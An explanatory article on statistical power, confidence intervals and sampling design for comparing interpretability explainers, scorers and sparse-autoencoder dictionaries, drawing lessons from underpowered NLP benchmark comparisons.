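# How many neurons, features or prompts are needed to compare interpretability methods and explainer models

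## What is being compared, and what statistical power means

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained AI model do. Language models have too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use one language model to describe a part of another, and a third to test the description. There are now many methods for each step. Papers often report that one method is better than another because its average score was higher over a sample of parts. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the sample, the spread of the scores and the gap between the averages.

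### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. A neuron is a single built-in unit of the model, with one activation per token. Neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, called the SAE's dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, with a strength that is zero on most text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that a dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that studies relying on human inspection usually look at around a hundred features.

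### From activations to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the explain-and-score method for neurons, and later researchers applied it to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) describes an open-source version and illustrates it with a real feature.

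Paulo and colleagues first run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For this feature, the active snippets included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A language model called the explainer then receives 40 such snippets, each 32 tokens long, along with the strength of the feature on the active tokens. Here it described the feature as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or a reversal. A second language model, the scorer, gets this description and a new set of snippets without their activations. It predicts which snippets activate the feature, and the score measures how well its predictions match the record. For most of their method comparisons, they used 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets per feature.

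Four versions of the score are common. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predicted activations *p*, taken over all tokens in the feature's test texts:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)²]

A perfect prediction gives 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the truth give 0.

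In detection, the scorer reads a whole snippet and answers yes or no to whether it activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues' scorer prompts include a worked example for a feature described as American football positions, specifically the tight end. In detection, a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a yes and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a no. In fuzzing, a snippet about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked gets a no, even though its topic is football.

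Some papers grade these answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive items that get a yes and the share of negative items that get a no. Others use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. On either measure, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

Purity measures how well a feature detects the concept in its description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rate natural texts 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and discards the ambiguous 1s. It then ranks the remaining texts by how strongly the feature responds and computes the average precision. A feature that responds as strongly to unrelated texts as to texts expressing the concept has low purity. Suppose the concept appears in three of five texts, and these rank first,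 second and fourth. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92.

These scores can differ widely for the same description. Paulo and colleagues found a feature for web addresses whose description had a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. The scorer could recognise a marked address but could not tell which part of it the feature responded to. Anyone claiming that one method is better therefore has to say which score they used.

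A scorer might also do well for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs in which the non-activating snippets tended to carry more marks than the activating ones. A rule that only counted marks, given how many the non-activating snippets had, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Chen does not show that published rankings are wrong, but a high fuzzing score on such data is weak evidence of a good description, and sampling more features would not fix this.

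### What papers compare

The simplest comparison changes the explainer and holds everything else fixed. Others change the scorer, to see whether a cheaper model leads to the same conclusions, or the model under study, to see whether larger models are harder to explain. Bills and colleagues ran experiments of all three kinds. A fourth kind compares dictionaries. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for three SAE designs. Two explainers can describe the same features, but a feature in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in another, so the paper had to compare whole distributions of scores. Comparisons of circuit methods, which look for the set of components that together produce some behaviour, usually sample prompts rather than features.

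In each case the sample represents something larger, and a very small sample can favor either side of the comparison. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compared descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations with descriptions based on examples from its whole range. The whole-range description scored higher on fuzzing for a feature about buffers, 0.95 to 0.80, but lower for a feature about food, 0.57 to 0.89. A researcher who had looked at only one of these features would have drawn a firm conclusion that depended on which feature it was.

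### The same gap with 25 features and with 400

Suppose explainer A's fuzzing score, averaged over every feature in a dictionary, is 0.03 higher than explainer B's. A researcher can estimate this gap by picking some features at random, having both explainers describe each one, subtracting B's score from A's for each feature, and averaging the differences.

A reasonable guess for the standard deviation of the differences across features is 0.15. In one set-up that Paulo and colleagues tested, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. If the scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 0.19/1.35, or about 0.14. The detection scores imply about 0.16. If each explainer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the correlation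 in real data could be quite different.

The standard error describes how far the estimate would typically be from the truth if the researcher repeated the study with new features. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of features. With 25 features it is 0.15/5 = 0.03, as large as the gap. With 400 it is 0.15/20 = 0.0075, so sixteen times as many features make the estimate only four times as precise. The standard error accounts for chance in which features the researcher picked, but not for the effects of choices that every feature shares, such as the collection of texts.

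A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the researcher repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that many people overstate the certainty that a given interval contains the true value. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which happens when the 95% interval excludes zero.

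An effect size describes how big the gap is, regardless of sample size. The raw gap of 0.03 is one effect size. Another is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.03/0.15 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It is realistic to plan for a small effect, since most of the gaps van der Ben and colleagues found between SAE designs were small or negligible.

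Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the true gap has a given size. Write D for the true gap, s for the standard error and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the formula:

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

With 25 features D/s is 1 and power is 17%. With 400 features D/s is 4 and power is 98%.

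The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true gap that a study would detect with 80% power, the customary target. It equals 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated gap. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which is needed for significance, and 0.84, the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. Solving this relation for the number of features gives the sample-size formula.

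| | 25 features | 400 features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
| 95% interval, if the observed gap is 0.03 | −0.029 to 0.089 | 0.015 to 0.045 |
| p-value, if the observed gap is 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.00006 |
| Power, if the true gap is 0.03 | 17% | 98% |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| Average size of a significant gap, if the true gap is 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

These figures use the normal distribution. The t-distribution, which is the better choice for 25 features, would make the small study look slightly worse.

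### When a small study finds something

In the last row of the table, with 25 features, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 × 0.03 = 0.059 to count as significant, but the true gap is only 0.03. A researcher who estimates the gap exactly right will therefore report no significant difference, and any significant estimate in A's favour is too large by a factor of almost two or more. On average, the significant estimates are 2.5 times too large. Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error, and they call the factor the exaggeration ratio.

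A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction, which here means one that favours B when A is the better explainer. In the example, fewer than 1% of significant results from 25 features would have the wrong sign, but the risk depends heavily on the true gap. If A were better by only 0.01, power would be about 6%, roughly one significant result in six would favour B, and significant results would exaggerate the gap sevenfold on average. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

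Statistical significance in such a small sample is a reason to doubt the estimated effect, because only overestimates pass the significance threshold. Gelman and Carlin discuss a psychology study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Swings in recent presidential campaigns had been small, so they took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. If that guess were right, the study would have had 6% power, and a significant result would have had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and would have exaggerated the difference 9.7 times on average.

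The same thing happens when researchers draw small samples from a large real dataset. In *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, a study of brain recordings, average power with samples of 30 was about 10%. Of the measurements that came out significant, 98.6% had effects more than five times as large as in the full data. A researcher who used one of those inflated effects to plan the next study would again choose too small a sample.

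*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* grants that these two error rates have some value in teaching but argues that they do little to help design a study. Its alternative to worrying about signs is to test whether the gap exceeds a minimum size, rather than whether it differs from zero. That seems a fair point about design, but it does not change the error rates of a small study that has already been published.

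### When a small study finds nothing

If A is truly better by 0.03, about 83 in every 100 studies with 25 features will fail to find a significant difference. A nonsignificant result therefore does not show that the explainers are equally good. The interval in the table runs from −0.029 to 0.089, so it is compatible with no gap, a slight advantage for B, or an advantage for A nearly three times the real one. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise caution that the small effects in their SAE comparison do not prove that the designs are equivalent.

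To argue that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to set a limit beforehand, below which a gap is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. If the limit were 0.05, the 400-feature interval of 0.015 to 0.045 would meet this requirement, even though the difference is also highly significant, but the 25-feature interval would not.

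## What NLP learned from its own underpowered comparisons

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and tests programs for working with human language. Its researchers usually compare two models by running both on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and seeing which scores higher. Comparing two explainers is much the same, with features in place of test questions. NLP researchers ran into the problem of small samples well before anyone scored explanations of neurons.

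Early critics worried mostly about missing or unsuitable significance tests. According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues found that papers in a leading NLP conference and journal routinely ignored significance testing or misapplied it. Suitable tests existed. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), for example, used McNemar's test for answers that are either right or wrong, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for accuracy on each sentence, and the bootstrap for parsing scores whose distribution is unknown. The bootstrap draws many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and records how much the gap between the models varies across them.

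*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) used a version of the bootstrap that Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues described in 2012. It averaged the gaps with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 to give a rule of thumb for how large a gap must be to count as significant. This threshold is easy to misuse when planning a study, because if the true gap equals the threshold, about half of all studies will observe a smaller gap and find no significant difference. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 1.4 times the threshold (2.8/1.96).

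In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) asked whether NLP's test sets were large enough for well-powered comparisons. They gave a general method for calculating statistical power and applied it to accuracy benchmarks, machine translation and human ratings.

### Calculating power by simulation

The method works for any test that a computer can run:

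1. Choose the significance test and the number of test questions.
2. Assume a true gap between the models, along with anything else that affects the test, such as how often the models agree.
3. Write a program that generates artificial results under those assumptions.
4. Generate one set of results, run the test on it, and record the estimated gap and the p-value.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs in which the result is significant and the gap has the right sign.

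The same runs also show how far significant results exaggerate the true gap, and how often they have the wrong sign.

Card and colleagues give an example with 500 test questions. They assume that a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one and that the two models agree on 90% of questions, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. On the remaining 10%, the new model must then be the only correct one 6% of the time and the old model 4% of the time. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If *b* is the number of questions that only the new model gets right and *c* the number that only the old model gets right, the test statistic is:

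χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The simulated power was about 25%, and the significant results exaggerated the gap by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power rose to nearly 80% and that factor fell to 1.1.

The normal formula from the previous section gives similar answers. The difference on each question is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of √(0.10 − 0.02²), or 0.316. With 500 questions, the standard error is 0.014 and the power is 29%. With 2,000 questions, the power is 81%.

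The required sample size depends heavily on how often the models agree. If they agreed on 97.5% of questions, 500 questions would be enough to detect the same 2-point gap, because far fewer disagreements would add noise. Likewise, comparing two explainers that tend to succeed and fail on the same features would take fewer features than comparing two that behave quite differently.

The difficult step in calculating power is guessing the true gap. Card and colleagues advise against taking it from the study's own result, since power calculated that way only restates the p-value. They suggest using earlier data and calculating power for a range of possible gaps. They tried this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with a public leaderboard. Of 143 submissions, 19 did well enough on a separate validation set to have at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best. On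 the test set, 14 of those 19 improvements (74%) were significant, compared with only 3 of the other 124. This is good evidence that calculating power beforehand can work, at least when the earlier data come from the same source as the test data.

### Benchmarks that were too small

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks that researchers often used at the time. For each task scored by accuracy, Card and colleagues estimated the MDE for a new model against the best existing one. They then compared this MDE with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

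| Task | Test questions | MDE (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, shows how these figures are calculated. The best model had an accuracy of 92%. Card and colleagues used the answers of ten strong models to fit an equation that predicts how often two models agree, given their accuracies. For MRPC it predicts about 94.2% agreement, or disagreement on 5.8% of sentence pairs. With 1,725 pairs, the standard error is √(0.058/1,725) = 0.0058, and the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is 2.8 times that, or 1.62 points. The typical claimed gain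 was 0.63 points. Detecting it would take (1.62/0.63)², or about 6.6, times as many pairs, roughly 11,000.

Low power is a problem beyond the three small test sets. On the five larger tasks, the average claimed gain was above the MDE, but those averages include some early, unusually large improvements, and gains shrink as scores approach 100%. Card and colleagues also predicted the size of the next improvement on each of the eight tasks, and it exceeded the MDE only on QNLI. They suggested that researchers either expand test sets like MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

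"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" also re-examined 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which had not reported a significance test on the test set. It predicted the gap and the agreement between models for each claim from the other comparisons, then used them to calculate power. Only 46% of the claims had a predicted power of 80% or more. When the observed gains were compared with the minimum detectable effect instead, between 27% and 78% of the claims cleared it, depending on the assumed agreement, and the paper considered the assumption behind the 78% unlikely. The 46% also depends on the assumed agreement, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but it is hard to conclude from these data that the literature was mostly well powered.

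The objection that practical importance matters more than statistical significance has some force. In the QQP row, almost 400,000 questions make a gain of 0.11 points detectable, but it is hard to think of a user who would notice it. This is a reason to decide in advance which gains would matter. It does not justify a claim based on too few questions, because nobody can judge whether a gain is important without knowing whether it exists.

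Others object to p-values altogether. Card and colleagues accept that common research and publishing practices can undermine significance testing, but they think it would be premature to abandon it. Most NLP papers already follow the logic of a test, even if they don't run one, because they assume the old model is as good as the new one until the results show otherwise. If researchers dropped the test, they would presumably keep making the same claims with fewer checks. Reporting an interval answers much of the objection, because it shows both the size of the difference between models and the uncertainty.

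Significance tests can also make a paper's reporting more candid. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) compares a method for shortening prompts with the strongest of seven alternatives. Across 56 comparisons, the method had no significant wins and nine significant losses, and the other 47 results were inconclusive.

### Translations and human ratings

BLEU, a common score for machine translation, measures how many word sequences a system's translations share with human translations. Like some other scores, it is calculated over the whole set at once rather than averaged over questions, so Card and colleagues used a randomization test. The test picks a random subset of sentences, swaps the two systems' translations of them, recalculates the gap in scores, and repeats this thousands of times. If the systems were equally good, the swaps would make no systematic difference,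 so the recalculated gaps show how large a gap chance alone can produce.

To simulate new data, they measured how much each swap changed the gap in four comparisons of English–German systems. They concluded that a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point. The averages of their fitted values imply a standard error of about 0.38 points, which puts the MDE at nearly 1.1. The estimates come from a single language pair, but the approach also applies to the correlations and precision scores used in interpretability, which, like BLEU, are not simple averages over individual examples.

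Comparisons based on human ratings were worse. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference and put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. A third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each item received.

Their simulation let items vary in quality, raters vary in generosity, and raters respond differently to each model. With as much variation as they found in most of the large datasets they examined, three raters and 100 items were enough only if the true difference was about 0.2 or more, a fifth of the scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item. A simulation that treated all raters as identical could have made the same studies look large enough.

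### Error bars for small evaluations

Language models have since become much better, and many evaluations have become smaller because hard questions are expensive to write. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. With few questions, this approximation can be poor.

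Suppose a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right. The estimated standard deviation is zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every accuracy is equally likely, then updates on the data, gives almost the same range.

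Bowyer and colleagues generated thousands of artificial evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how many confidence intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger in smaller samples, and the bootstrap also did poorly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level. When two models were compared on the same questions, only the Bayesian methods remained reliable in small samples.

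A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which many readers wrongly think a p-value gives. Critics usually object that the result depends on the starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues tested this with models that were much better or worse than the uniform assumption implies, and found that Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones.

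They agree that the normal approximation is fine for large samples, but they give no fixed number at which it becomes safe. An error of 2.5 percentage points in coverage at 100 questions is fairly mild compared with the other problems in this section. In interpretability, their warning applies most directly to a single feature tested on a handful of snippets, or to a circuit that either works or fails on each of 30 prompts. It applies less to an average over several hundred features, each with its own graded score.

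### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A language model may give different answers when someone asks it the same question twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction variance but not the data variance, which would remain even if the model always gave the same answer.

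On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap needed to show a significant difference between two models depends on the analysis. Wang calculates that for two models with an accuracy of about 50%, the observed gap must reach 11 points if the researcher treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, 8 points if the researcher compares the models problem by problem, and 2 to 4 points if the researcher also averages repeated answers. The corresponding MDEs are about 1.4 times as large as these significance thresholds, or roughly 16 points for the first analysis and 3 to 6 for the last.

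In most of the evaluations that Wang examined, prediction noise was larger than data noise once the models were compared on the same questions, but this depended on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, data noise was larger when the models' answers were less random. All of this evidence comes from questions with right and wrong answers. In interpretability, features correspond to questions, and repeated explanations or new draws of text correspond to repeated answers, but the balance of noise may be quite different for explanation scores.

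Whether a gap in accuracy is large enough to need no significance test depends on the noise. With 164 programming problems and unrelated answers, a 10-point gap would not be significant. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and found that a 1.5-point gap was significant even after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. A 6.2-point gap on the same exam was beyond serious doubt. A test adds little in such a case, but recognising one requires calculating the standard error, which is most of the work of testing.

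Wang accepts that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But once several models have some successes, ranking them takes ordinary statistics. Similarly, one remarkable feature shows that a dictionary contains something interesting, but it is very little evidence about whether the dictionary's features are better on average than another dictionary's.

### Noise that more questions do not reduce

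Many evaluations now use a language model as a judge, much as interpretability researchers use a scorer. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions affect every question at once. In the April 2026 version of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the usual standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 43% too small for a safety benchmark and 57% too small for MMLU. In a task that rated the ideology of texts, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time.

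For the safety benchmark, three judges assessed 141 responses using five versions of the instructions. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 5%. Using three judges and three wordings cost nine times as much as the basic design and reduced the standard error by 49%. The full design, with many repeated judgements, cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduced the error by only another 3%. The shares of variance differ between tasks, so they don't show how much a scorer would contribute in an interpretability study.

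Larger samples can make confidence intervals less trustworthy. Messing tested this with 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 100 contests, the usual intervals from a single judge and a single wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000, only 78% contained the average over all the judges and wordings. The extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result for one judge and one wording.

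The same thing would happen with explainers. Suppose the gap between explainers A and B varies across scorers with a standard deviation of 0.02, a figure chosen only for illustration. As before, the differences across features have a standard deviation of 0.15.

| | 400 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from features alone | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |
| Standard error including the choice of scorer | 0.0214 | 0.0201 |
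| Actual coverage of the usual 95% interval | 51% | 12% |

Here, coverage means the chance that the interval contains the average gap over all the scorers the researcher might have used. Using 25 times as many features barely changes the true uncertainty but cuts the reported uncertainty by four fifths. The narrow interval is correct if the researcher only wants to know which explainer does better with this scorer.

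### Scarce questions and plentiful features

NLP researchers often had no choice about their sample size. MRPC had 1,725 test pairs, and a larger test set would have needed more people to write and label examples. An SAE dictionary has tens or hundreds of thousands of features, and scoring another one takes only some computing time and a few more calls to a language model. When a comparison uses only 25 randomly chosen features, it is therefore usually because the researchers decided to stop there. Comparisons that need human raters are the exception, since raters cost as much in interpretability as in any other field.

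Because features are easy to add, a researcher who finds p = 0.08 with 200 features may be tempted to add 100 more, test again, and repeat until the result is significant. Card and colleagues warn that this procedure can always produce a significant result eventually, even when there is no real difference. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of features beforehand or using a stopping rule that accounts for repeated tests.

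Large samples also make it easy to detect gaps that do not matter. With 10,000 features and the same standard deviation of 0.15, the MDE is about 0.004. A difference that small in fuzzing score could come from a quirk of the pipeline. One way to check is to run explainer A twice and see whether the difference between the two runs' scores is close to zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this kind of null test for changes in a model's behaviour, comparing two independent samples from the same model.

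Interpretability researchers have few scorers, text collections and separately trained dictionaries. In the example above, scoring 400 features with one scorer gives a standard error of 0.021. Scoring 100 features with each of four scorers takes the same number of scoring runs and needs only a quarter as many explanations. Even if the differences between features are the same for every scorer, the standard error falls to √(0.015² + 0.01²), or 0.018.

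## Stating the comparison: which population, which pairing, which difference matters

The calculation with four scorers assumed that the researcher wanted a conclusion about scorers in general. But "explainer A beats explainer B" can mean several things, and each requires sampling something different. In the table, the corpus is the text that the snippets come from.

| Claim | What to sample | What the claim takes as given |
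|---|---|---|
| A scored higher on these 400 features | Nothing more, except repeat measurements if the scores are noisy | The features, dictionary, scorer and corpus |
| A is better on this dictionary | Features | The dictionary, scorer and corpus |
| A is better on dictionaries trained in this way | Separately trained dictionaries, and features within each | The training method, scorer and corpus |
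| A is better with any reasonable scorer and corpus | Scorers and corpora, as well as features | The dictionary, and what counts as reasonable |

A researcher who scores all 16,384 features of a dictionary has no feature-sampling error in claims about that dictionary, but has a sample of only one dictionary for claims about the training method. Claims about a single dictionary are enough for someone choosing an explainer to label it. But a study that samples only features can mislead readers if its abstract says that explainer A is better, because they will apply this to other dictionaries and scorers too.

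### The fixed-effect fallacy

Statisticians call a factor random if the units in a study are a sample from a larger set that the conclusion is about, and fixed if the conclusion covers only those units. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers were treating their subjects as a sample but the words in their experiments as if they were the whole language.

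Suppose 30 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns happen to be more familiar. A researcher averages each person's reading times for the nouns and for the verbs, then tests the difference across people. A significant result shows that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but it is weak evidence about nouns in general. Testing 3,000 people would make the result much more significant, but the sample would still contain only these 20 nouns.

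Clark's remedy combines two tests. F₁ treats people as the sample and F₂ treats words as the sample. With two conditions, each F is the square of the effect divided by its standard error. The combined statistic, min F′, is:

1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂

If F₁ and F₂ are both 5, each test is significant in a large study (p ≈ 0.03). But min F′ is 2.5, which gives p ≈ 0.11. The formula adds the variance from people to the variance from words, much as the earlier example added the variance from features to the variance from scorers.

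Simulations by Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that the separate tests could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, and that the combined test, min F′, was too cautious when words varied little. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) objected in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that careful matching and counterbalancing of words removes much of the bias, so researchers do not always need the combined test. Having both explainers describe the same features is a similar precaution, since neither can get an easier set, but it does not correct for a scorer that favours A's writing style.

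### Why power can level off

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that when every participant responds to the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only toward a limit below 100%. The sample of stimuli sets this limit, which can be low.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, illustrate this with a medium effect (d = 0.5) and stimuli that each belong to only one of two conditions. If the stimuli account for 30% of the variance in responses, power cannot exceed about 20% with eight stimuli in total, or about 70% with 32. If they account for only 10% of the variance, the limit is just under 50% with eight stimuli and about 99% with 32.

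Variation between separately trained dictionaries can limit power in the same way. Suppose a researcher compares two training methods using four dictionaries from each, and the true gap is again 0.03. If the average scores of dictionaries trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 0.015, power cannot exceed about 65%, even with unlimited features. That standard deviation is illustrative, and a smaller one would make the limit unimportant.

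Judd and colleagues give rules of thumb for allocating a fixed budget. Enlarging the smaller sample, or the sample of whatever varies most, usually helps more than enlarging the other. When features belong to particular dictionaries, adding dictionaries usually helps more than adding features to the existing ones. Judd and colleagues also show that a study has more statistical power when each participant sees different stimuli than when everyone sees the same ones, if the number of responses per participant stays the same. In the earlier example, four scorers judged the same 100 features and the standard error was 0.018. With a different 100 features for each scorer, it would fall to √(0.0075² + 0.01²), or 0.0125, but this would require four times as many descriptions.

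A replication should follow the same logic. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, recommend using new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants. Rerunning two explainers on the same published list of features checks the scoring but not whether the list was unusual.

### Which comparisons can be paired

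Subtracting scores feature by feature, as in the first example with explainers A and B, removes the part of the variation that comes from some features being easier than others. A researcher can pair two scorers in the same way, by having them judge the same descriptions on the same snippets. If each method's scores have standard deviation σ and the two sets correlate at ρ, the standard errors with n features per method are:

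- paired: σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)
- separate samples: σ√(2/n)

If scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.15 across features and the two methods' scores correlate at ρ = 0.5, then with 400 features the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 0.0075 for the paired design and 0.0106 for separate samples. Separate samples would need 800 features per method to match the paired design. Judd and colleagues advise always choosing the paired design when there is a choice.

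Comparisons of dictionaries or models usually offer no such choice, because their features do not match. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests an architecture designed to have more interpretable neurons, sampled 100 neurons at random from each model. The new model scored 0.866 on average, and an ordinary one of the same width scored 0.667. A minimal ordinary model scored 0.565, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.61, which implies a standard error of about 0.026. If the other models' standard errors are similar, the standard error of a gap between two models is about 0.036. The gap of 0.199 between the new model and the ordinary one of the same width is more than five times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the minimal model and another ordinary one, which scored 0.605, is only about one standard error, so a sample of 100 neurons per model is too small to show which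 of the two is more interpretable.

Researchers can still pair two dictionaries by anchoring them to shared inputs. For each of 400 passages, they could take the feature that responds most strongly in each dictionary, score both, and analyse the differences by passage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind called sparse probing. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the test picks the features whose activity best separates positive from negative examples and measures how well they predict the concept. The concepts are the same for every dictionary, so scores can be paired by concept. But anchoring favours features that are active often or match the chosen concepts, so the result no longer describes the average feature in the dictionary.

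Separately trained dictionaries can also be paired by training run. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs that had the same starting weights and order of training data, but used a test for independent samples. A paired test across seeds might have been more sensitive, although they had only three seeds.

### Which features are in the sample

A sampling frame is the list from which the researcher picks. The simplest frame is every feature in the dictionary, each with an equal chance of being picked. Picking the features with the highest scores makes the comparison unfair if one of the explainers supplied those scores. It also gives an unstable list. When van der Ben and colleagues rescored the features with new text examples, the top ten or twenty by simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous top group about as much as chance would predict, or less.

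Some features are dead, meaning they are never or almost never active. Korznikov and colleagues excluded any feature active on less than one token in a million. This removed 0.1% of the features in the fully trained SAE and at most 1% in the partly random SAEs they reported, too few to change the average score much. If 1% of features scored 0.5 instead of 0.9, the average would drop by 0.004.

Rare features are a bigger problem. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million would probably never appear. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and sampled 300 candidates for the small model Pythia-160M, but 2,000 for the larger Apertus-8B. If about 250 were active in each case, the averages describe about five in six of Pythia's features and one in eight of Apertus's. Any difference between the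 two averages would then partly reflect which features were filtered out of each model.

A filter can create a gap between identical dictionaries. Suppose that in both, common features score 0.80 on average and the rarest fifth score 0.60, for an overall average of 0.76. If the researcher drops the rare features from only one dictionary, that dictionary will appear better by 0.04. Testing more features would make this false difference more statistically significant. Applying the same threshold to both dictionaries, and reporting how many features it removes from each, avoids most of this problem. When comparing two explainers, the researcher should also keep features for which only one explainer gave a usable description, perhaps scoring the failure at chance, because dropping them inflates the score of an explainer that fails on hard features. Changing the corpus can also remove features,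 and a pilot study has to measure how many.

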